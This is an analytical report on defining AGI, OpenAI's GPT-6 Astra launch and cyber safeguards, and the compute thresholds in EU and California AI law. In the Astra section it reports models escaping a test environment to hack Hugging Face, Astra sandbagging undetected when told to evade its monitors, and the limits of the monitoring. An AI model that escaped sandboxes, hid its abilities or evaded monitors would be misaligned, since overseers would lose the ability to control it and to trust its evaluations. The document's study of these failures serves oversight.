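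In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast date by 69 years, and asking for probabilities instead of years moved it by 17. Respondents at the 15th and 85th percentiles were 43 years apart. These three figures come from different calculations, so they can only be ranked roughly. They suggest that wording can affect forecasts more than real disagreement does, but that forecasters would still be decades apart if everyone agreed on a definition.

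### Forecasting something narrower

Forecasters can predict particular abilities instead of AGI. AI Impacts asked about 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. The forecast dates for these narrow tasks changed much less than those for human-level AI. Between 2022 and 2023, the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved one year closer on average, while the date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years closer and the date for AI that can do every occupation moved 48. This is partly because most of the narrow tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move.

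The way a question is asked affects forecasts even when the question is narrow. Among respondents who gave a probability, the median forecast was a 50% chance that the job of retail salesperson would be fully automatable by 2043. Among those who gave a year, about 85% thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or sooner.

Automated AI research is the narrow milestone that matters most for many safety plans, because it could leave people little time to react to what follows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy, cites tentative extrapolations that AI will be able to do months-long research projects in its own field by mid-2028. The paper also treats full automation of AI research in the next few years as a serious possibility. The mid-2028 date is close to Metaculus's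 date for weakly general AI and 14 years before the 2024 survey's date for AI that can do every task.

But "automated AI research" also needs a definition. The same working paper gives two figures for Anthropic. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, and in August AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. If a law required outside inspection once AI did half of a developer's research, Anthropic would be well past the threshold if the share were measured by approved code, but only about halfway there if it were measured by work done under high-level supervision. Hendrycks and colleagues' "recursive AI", which must do all the research without people, would require a third measure.

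Researchers disagree about whether self-improving AI already exists. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% said it does, a larger share than said the same of AGI. Playtech reports the definition as a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Respondents could reasonably say yes if they focused on "helps" and no if they focused on "little human involvement".

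An "intelligence explosion", in which research by AI makes progress much faster, is even harder to date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In AI Impacts' version, technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years, once AI does nearly all research and development. The median respondent to its 2023 survey thought the argument for this was about as likely to be right as wrong. A forecaster who required progress only to double in speed could give a much earlier date without being more optimistic about AI.

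The question about eight-hour software tasks is the clearest of these because it specifies the tasks, the success rate and how long the tasks take people. It is also the furthest from any particular harm, since a system could pass it and still be useless to someone planning to cause a pandemic. The share of a developer's research that AI does without close supervision is harder to measure, but it is directly relevant to whether people can still check that research. A government that wanted to inspect that research would need a forecast of the share, and a way of measuring it that was agreed before forecasting began.

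## GPT-6 Astra: a disputed claim of AGI and a safeguard set by a cyber threshold

People who define AGI differently will also disagree about whether it has arrived, as they did about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that Astra might be the first AGI. His suggestion does not seem to have changed any safeguard. OpenAI had just decided that the model was good enough at hacking to reach the highest danger level in the company's safety policy. That decision delayed parts of the model's development, limited who could use some of its abilities and put it under constant monitoring.

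### From a warning to a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on abilities that could cause severe harm, has two danger levels, High and Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

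| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused work on it that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large run |
| 1 September | Placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity |
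| 3 September | Began to release Astra |

"Welcome to the AGI era," Brockman told reporters that week, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. He was more careful in other remarks, calling it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He also expected that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Business Standard pointed out that OpenAI did not formally make this claim in its launch materials.

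Days earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. In January 2025 he had already called it "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, and preferred using OpenAI's five levels of progress to asking whether a system was AGI. By August 2025, Fortune (2025) was describing his "retreat from AGI language". It also cited a Wired report that people inside OpenAI had debated whether a paper on measuring AI progress might make it harder for the company to declare AGI later.

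Altman and Brockman could both be right. But if AGI is as poorly defined as Altman thinks, Brockman's remark gives the public very little information about what Astra can do.

Other people's reactions varied as much. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Huang didn't give a test for AGI in his post. Walsh's standard is clear but very strict, since failing one such task would disqualify a system that could do most office work.

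### Two scores on one test

Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same Astra model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the program that connects a model to the game. A model plays the game over many separate requests, so its score depends on what it can keep between them. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the history when it gets too long.

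| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. On these games, at least, keeping track of earlier work mattered more than doing more reasoning about the next step.

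Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web did so too, according to its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still an eightfold improvement.

A second, weaker complaint concerns a change in Astra's reported score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft announcement listed 98.6%, but the published page listed 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both figures, one at maximum effort and one at high effort, and OpenAI reports a model's best score at any setting. The change may only mean that OpenAI used the result from a different setting. It is harder to explain why the company cut Astra's published rate of made-up claims from 4.2% to 2.0% and then changed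 it back, which two Stanford researchers criticised.

The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter score is probably the better guide to danger, because a criminal would use the whole product. OpenAI's own safety policy is to test a model with its strongest settings and the best supporting software available.

ARC Prize denied that either score showed AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it had warned when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system can do this. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a new nurse or shop manager has to learn where the rules are unclear and other people keep changing the situation. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to solve the games with the Standard harness, so passing the test is something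 like a minimum requirement. Astra failed with that harness and passed only with OpenAI's memory software.

Still, the result matters for definitions that treat efficient learning as the core of intelligence. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

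### Which definitions could support the claim

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as the achievement, and proposes a two-part way to judge claims like Brockman's. The first part uses five criteria to score how suitable a definition is for settling a public dispute. The second covers who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who can change it. The framework is a single author's unvalidated preprint from June 2026. Its verdicts predate Astra, so the right-hand column below applies its categories to Astra and is not one of its results.

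| Kind of definition | What would support a claim of AGI | Evidence on Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Better results than a stated group of people on stated tasks | Fewer actions than the median successful player on most ARC-AGI-3 levels |
| Economic | Evidence that the system can replace people in most paid work | Scores on work-like tests, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench, which don't measure replacement |
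| Levels of capability | Skilled-adult performance on most cognitive tasks | Apparently no published grade |
| Psychometric | Full marks on ten human abilities, including long-term memory | Apparently no published score |
| Skill acquisition | Human efficiency at learning any skill | Strong results, but only in closed games |
| Deflationary | Nothing, because the question has no yes-or-no answer | None needed |

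On this evidence, Astra could count as AGI only under a definition based on task performance, and mainly because whoever makes the claim chooses the tasks and the people Astra is compared with. Another choice gives a different answer. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1, a rival model from Anthropic, scored 65.7. If a high average on such tests made Astra AGI, the case for Claude Fable 5.1 would be stronger, and the case for Sol would be almost as strong.

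The economic definition matters most here because it is the one in OpenAI's charter. Astra made clear progress at operating a computer, the ability Brockman stressed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75. This is some evidence of the autonomy that the charter requires. But Live Science reports that Astra ranked below Sol on a version of GDPval, the test of tasks from 44 occupations. Neither result shows whether an employer could hand over most jobs to Astra.

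Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, went further, telling Information Age that Astra could not have met the threshold on the public evidence because no stable definition exists to measure it against. That objection would rule out any claim of AGI, however capable the system. It seems fairer to OpenAI to object only that Brockman could have named a definition and a test, which would have let others check whether Astra passed.

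His remark also does badly on Aguilera Briones's second set of questions. OpenAI wrote the charter's definition, sells the model, and can change the definition when it likes. The expert panel that would once have had to confirm AGI under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is gone. However, OpenAI also wrote the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, judged whether Astra had reached it, and can revise it. The threshold is more useful mainly because it specifies a testable ability and what the company must do next.

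### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI starts with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and works back to the abilities that could cause it. It currently tracks three abilities closely. To qualify, an ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

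| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering of a biological threat without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
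| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do harm inside the company or if it were stolen.

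The decision begins with automated tests, and OpenAI sets a warning score for each in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and can ask for deeper tests. It then makes what the policy calls a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

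Astra reached different levels in different fields. It reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, but in biology it scored below the provisional warning marks for Critical on all four of OpenAI's current tests. On a test of AI research skills, it fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which was below the warning mark for High. OpenAI could not have learned from the label "AGI" which of the three fields needed stronger protection.

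Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use the same basic method. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. But the thresholds differ. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the policy, points out that Anthropic set its line at a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's Critical level requires five times the pace. Google DeepMind's thresholds, called "critical capability levels", don't correspond to OpenAI's Critical level either. Two companies could therefore both call a model's ability "critical" and mean quite different things.

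### Where the thresholds are vague

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A hardened system has extra protections against attack. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes one hardened, so applying the threshold requires interpretation.

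OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company gave the model a goal, the target software's source code and some standard tools, while human experts watched but gave no advice. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, though the experts later found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

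Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 attacks against real software and hardware. Astra succeeded at 86 and Sol at 34. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Someone who took "hardened" to mean "fully hardened" could use these results to argue that Astra was not Critical. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but a less cautious company could have used the same vague wording to keep Astra at High and avoid the stricter rules.

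Test scores alone can't settle the matter, because models may have seen the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In one case it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used another it recalled from training. On flaws made public after its training data ended, it scored 39%, compared with 5.5% for Sol.

Other thresholds have similar problems. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch asks whether the High level in biology means helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. It also objects to the word "automating" in the High cyber threshold, because a model might make human hackers far more effective before it could replace them.

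The Critical threshold for self-improvement may also come too late. At five times the pace of 2024, seven months of research would produce almost three years' worth of progress (7 × 5 = 35 months) before OpenAI could be sure that the speed-up had lasted "several months". OpenAI lists an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but that is hardly more precise. The critique proposes halting development once an independent body finds that a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. This would first require building much longer tests than METR's.

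The same ability could also require weaker protection because another company had been careless. Under a clause that Fortune highlighted in April 2025, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor, and judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

### What the cyber threshold changed

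Some of the measures that summer were responses to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI links the two-week pause in training mainly to that incident, although its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the early evidence on Astra. The company would probably have tightened its test environments even if Astra had been poor at hacking.

Other safeguards depended directly on the threshold. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored every internal use of Astra that involved tools. Previously, it had monitored only some kinds of training and testing. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are supposed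 to stop the work. That is quick compared with the 12 hours Astra spent attacking an operating system, but far too slow to prevent an action that takes seconds. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Because of the threshold, the public version of Astra refuses advanced requests, such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a small group of testers would get those abilities first, followed by approved defenders. OpenAI also trained the model to resist tricks. On a set of requests designed to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol 59%. If an attacker could make 20 independent attempts at Astra's rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 83% (1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83), so refusals alone would not be enough. Monitoring of released models can also stop a task automatically,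 and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this will sometimes interrupt innocent work.

It is less clear whether OpenAI fully followed its policy. For a Critical model, the policy requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed that, in 2025, the company had not yet specified any. When the situation arose, OpenAI paused the work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest. This fits the policy if the new controls were the safeguards it had yet to specify. But OpenAI had expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August 2026 it still described the update as future work.

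The monitoring relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than Sol. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without detection. OpenAI found this only when it instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and in its other tests Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol. Even so, the finding makes a low score on a safety test less reassuring, because a model that hid its abilities might be placed below a threshold that it had passed.

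None of these measures depended on whether Astra was AGI, because no threshold in OpenAI's policy mentions the term. The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reach the public as planned either. According to Live Science, OpenAI abandoned the release because of safety concerns.

### Whether safety work needs the word

People who think safety work doesn't need the term AGI can point to Astra. OpenAI acted on a specific danger before the argument about AGI was resolved, and engineers who disagreed with Brockman could still agree that the model had broken into a browser. If OpenAI's policy had applied only to AGI, the company would first have had to decide what AGI was, and it had a commercial interest in the answer.

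Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, is a well-known critic of the term AGI. She compares it to a cloud that seems to have a shape from far away but turns fuzzy close up. The comparison fits the term's history. When no machine could hold a conversation, almost any definition of AGI ruled out the same systems. Now that models are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, definitions that once seemed interchangeable lead to different conclusions about which systems qualify. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AGI is not a milestone, because no single level of ability would suddenly transform the world.

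The best reply is that separate thresholds can miss dangers that come from general ability, partly because a company tracks only a few abilities and chooses them with particular disasters in mind. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025 because it did not fit the policy's definition of severe harm. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with many of the effects of persuasive AI, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. Harm that builds up slowly, such as people losing their jobs or leaving more and more decisions to AI, will usually not meet the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy.

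Another reason is that abilities can be more dangerous together, as Morris and colleagues argued. Suppose an extortion campaign has six steps, including researching the victim, making a convincing phone call, breaking in and moving money. If the steps are independent, a model that succeeds at each one 60% of the time completes the campaign about 5% of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). If its success rate on every step rises to 80%, it completes the campaign about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.262). That is more than a fivefold increase, but a policy that tests each skill separately and sets its threshold at 90% would not trigger a response.

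OpenAI partly recognises this in its policy. It warns that a model with strong hacking skills and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction, could get past the safeguards that control every other risk. Yet the policy lists long-range autonomy only as a research topic, with no High or Critical level. On 29 September, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Such a product can increase how much a model does without supervision, even if its hacking test scores stay the same.

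This is a good argument for measuring breadth and autonomy, but measuring them doesn't require deciding whether a system is AGI. Developers could test whole projects that need many skills at once. Irregular already does this for hacking with a set of ten long scenarios, and Astra solved nine of them at least once. A similar test for fraud or political manipulation would have to combine persuasion, planning and handling money, and OpenAI's policy would also need a threshold based on the test's results.

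## The EU AI Act and California's law: compute thresholds in place of AGI

OpenAI wrote the cyber threshold that restricted GPT-6 Astra and can change it, whereas the European Union and California have put thresholds into law. Neither law makes AGI a legal category. Both place the heaviest duties on developers mainly according to how much computation they used to train a model, and both describe the harms those developers must look for. Officials can therefore identify these developers without deciding whether a model is as capable as a person.

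### General-purpose AI in European law

*Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines 70 terms, but not AGI. The closest is "general-purpose AI model", a model that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This definition avoids most of the choices involved in defining AGI, because it doesn't compare models with humans, specify a cost or require autonomy. The chatbots of 2023, which Morris and colleagues rated only as emerging AGI, would probably meet it.

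The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. It therefore seems to exclude any model that a company uses only for its own research, however dangerous the model is.

A company can't easily tell from words like "significant generality" whether the law covers its model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test based on training computation and type of output, because the Commission thought it impossible to list all the tasks that a general-purpose model must do. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn written descriptions into images or video.

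The test has exceptions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech passes it but doesn't count as a general-purpose model, because it does too few things. An unusually general model still counts even if it is too small to pass. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation. It had based its first proposal partly on several models from universities and non-profit groups, which it decided were not typical of what the law should cover. The threshold therefore reflects both what a model can do and a view about who should have to do the paperwork.

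### Systemic risk and the line at 10²⁵

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists two sets of duties, which have applied since August 2025. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. A provider whose model has "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

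The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because the model could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the model. The definition is broad enough to include misuse, misalignment and many structural risks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples such as making chemical weapons easier to develop, losing control of autonomous models, and large-scale disinformation.

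One of the two ways a model can enter this class, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, is to have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't create a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

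The second is a decision by the Commission, which can designate a model below the line if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. *Recital 111* lists some factors the Commission can consider: the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, the tools the model can use, and its autonomy. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Autonomy can therefore determine how strictly the law treats a general-purpose model, even though it isn't part of the Act's definition of one.

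The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced models have shown. This standard rises as models improve, but many dangers don't depend on how a model ranks. A model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus in 2026 could still do so in 2029, but by then its provider could argue that it no longer matched the most advanced models. The Commission would then have to decide whether the model's impact alone justified keeping it in the systemic-risk class.

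### California's frontier models

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). That total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer.

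Anyone who trains a frontier model has some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. The revenue condition protects small companies from costs they might struggle to bear, but revenue is a poor indicator of danger. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train a very powerful model without taking on the additional duties.

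SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results in a single incident: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
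- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

These numbers are far lower than those OpenAI uses to define severe harm. But the second item on the list is narrow because it requires the model to act autonomously. If a hacker used a model to plan an attack on a hospital network and approved each step, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition, even if the hacker could not have done it without the model. The weapons item has no such requirement, since expert-level help is enough. The words "single incident" also exclude most structural risks, such as job losses spread over several years.

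| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic class | General-purpose AI model | Foundation model |
| Class with extra duties | Model with systemic risk | Frontier model |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
| Another way into that class | Commission decision | None |
| Revenue condition | None | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| Harm the developer must consider | Broad effects on health, safety, rights and society | Deaths, injuries or property damage on a large scale in one incident |

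SB 53 also covers models that a company hasn't released. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. This requirement matters especially for automated AI research.

According to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite, neither law combines related incidents that are too small to count individually, and neither requires developers to report near misses. If a fraud campaign used one model to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, the losses would total $2 billion. Whether the campaign counted as a catastrophe under California's law could depend on whether officials treated it as one incident or 100,000.

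### One model under both laws

A common approximation for the computation needed to train a language model is:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words that the model reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

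For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but only 36% of California's. EU law would presume that the model had systemic risk, while California's law wouldn't classify it as a frontier model, regardless of its developer's revenue or its capabilities. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the EU's threshold at about 4 trillion training tokens and California's at about 42 trillion.

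A compute threshold is far more precise than any definition of AGI in use. A developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens before training begins, so it can work out its likely duties before spending the money. A capability threshold can't give as much notice, because testers need a trained model to examine. Anyone who disputes the compute figure can check those two numbers without deciding which tasks count or which humans to compare with.

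A model's total parameter count can be misleading, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion per token, its training would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

### What the calculation leaves out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In the image-recognition study that Aguirre cites, the computation needed fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 6.4 × 10²³ in 2026. A model with that ability could then stay below both laws' thresholds.

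Companies also keep training larger models, so more of them cross a fixed threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold in the coming months. A threshold that lawmakers meant for the most advanced models can therefore end up covering large models that are no longer exceptional and missing small ones that can do what only large ones used to.

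Both thresholds measure computation used in training, but a model can also become more capable through changes in how it is used. Maximum reasoning and OpenAI's memory software each raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games without adding to its training computation. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) concludes that rules based only on the scale of training are likely to be incomplete. He cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by international experts, as evidence of recent gains from extra computation during use and from training after the main run.

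European law counts some of this later training. The 10²⁵ total includes the computation a developer uses before deployment to fine-tune a model and to generate artificial training data, such as millions of examples that a large model writes to train a smaller one. It doesn't include the reasoning that a model does for customers, or the tools that customers connect to it.

The rules on later changes have a similar gap. Another company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For the model in the calculation, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Somebody could probably remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that amount.

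The general ability of Tern, the imaginary office system, is spread across thirty models. Suppose its developer trained each one separately with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total would be 1.5 × 10²⁶, above both thresholds, but each model would be below both. If each did only one kind of office work, none might count as a general-purpose model. The Act has a separate term, "general-purpose AI system", but such a system must be based on a general-purpose model. On a literal reading, Tern could therefore do all common kinds of desk work and still fall outside the rules for general-purpose AI. A court might try to avoid that result, but it would find little support in the wording.

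### How well compute tracks risk

There seems to be no published study that measures how closely training computation tracks the harm a model could do. The Commission itself calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and it is an even less direct proxy for danger, which also depends on safeguards, access and users.

The best recent evidence is indirect, and some of it comes from the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from governments, companies and universities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The *Consensus* reports that models whose weights anyone can download are about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It also reports a large rise in sexual images made of people without their consent, which it attributes to open models that can produce convincing fake videos and to companies without effective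 safeguards. Nobody could have predicted this rise from a FLOP count, since two models trained with the same amount of computation can have very different protections.

The Commission's guidelines treat a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to simulate physical systems as outside the general-purpose class. By the same reasoning, a model trained only to design viruses would also be outside it, so the rules on systemic risk would not apply, although the model could be more dangerous than most chatbots. Other laws may still cover it.

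A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first. The most capable general models have usually needed a lot of computation, and a provider can challenge the EU's presumption if its model is weak. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error, because companies have no reason to volunteer for extra duties. The EU relies on the Commission to find and designate such models, but California's SB 53 gives the state no similar power.

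It is unclear how well the European system will work. The law requires the Commission to change the threshold and add tests of ability when necessary to keep up with technology. According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had asked for an update by April 2026, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still contains the 10²⁵ figure. An earlier report, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), cites an internal document that gave lower priority to the Commission's work on the criteria for designation. If that is still true, the Commission is neglecting the part of the law that is supposed to correct the threshold's mistakes.

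### Descriptions without numbers

Most other governments that define this kind of AI don't use a compute threshold. Schwab and colleagues examined 101 legal and policy documents from 20 jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Seventeen jurisdictions defined general-purpose AI or a related class, such as generative AI. Fifteen of those relied only on a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both. The other two, the EU and South Korea, also used a capability trigger and let officials designate particular models.

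Schwab and colleagues classify a compute threshold as a capability trigger. This classification is convenient for comparing laws, but it hides the main weakness of compute thresholds, which is that they measure the computation used to train a model and not what the model can do.

Three-quarters of the binding documents in their sample imposed duties without defining general-purpose AI. This can be sensible when the duties depend on the harm. A law against making sexual images of children with AI, for example, doesn't need to establish whether the software was general. A definition becomes necessary when a government wants developers to test a model before anyone has misused it.

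### Where official documents still use AGI

The *International AI Safety Report* and both editions of the *Singapore Consensus* limit their scope to general-purpose AI. This scope can cover fraud, cyberattacks and failures of present systems, as well as a future loss of control, without requiring prior agreement on whether any of the systems is AGI.

Both editions also define AGI, in identical words. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, describe it as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, which they say implies a high degree of autonomy and the ability to do most economically valuable remote work. The definition appears in a glossary that only explains how the document uses its terms, and they do not claim it is better than others.

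The step from cognitive ability to autonomy is questionable. Yoshua Bengio helped write both editions, but his Scientist AI proposal depends on the idea that a system can be highly intelligent without being an agent. The glossary also says that its use of terms such as AGI is close to the original definitions, including Gubrud's. But Gubrud's definition required a machine that could replace a human mind almost anywhere in industry or war, which covers more than remote work.

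These problems have little effect on the advice. The 2026 edition sorts its priorities for policymakers by type of harm or system, including cyber misuse, biological weapons, child safety and AI agents, and none of them depends on AGI arriving or on the glossary's entry for the term.

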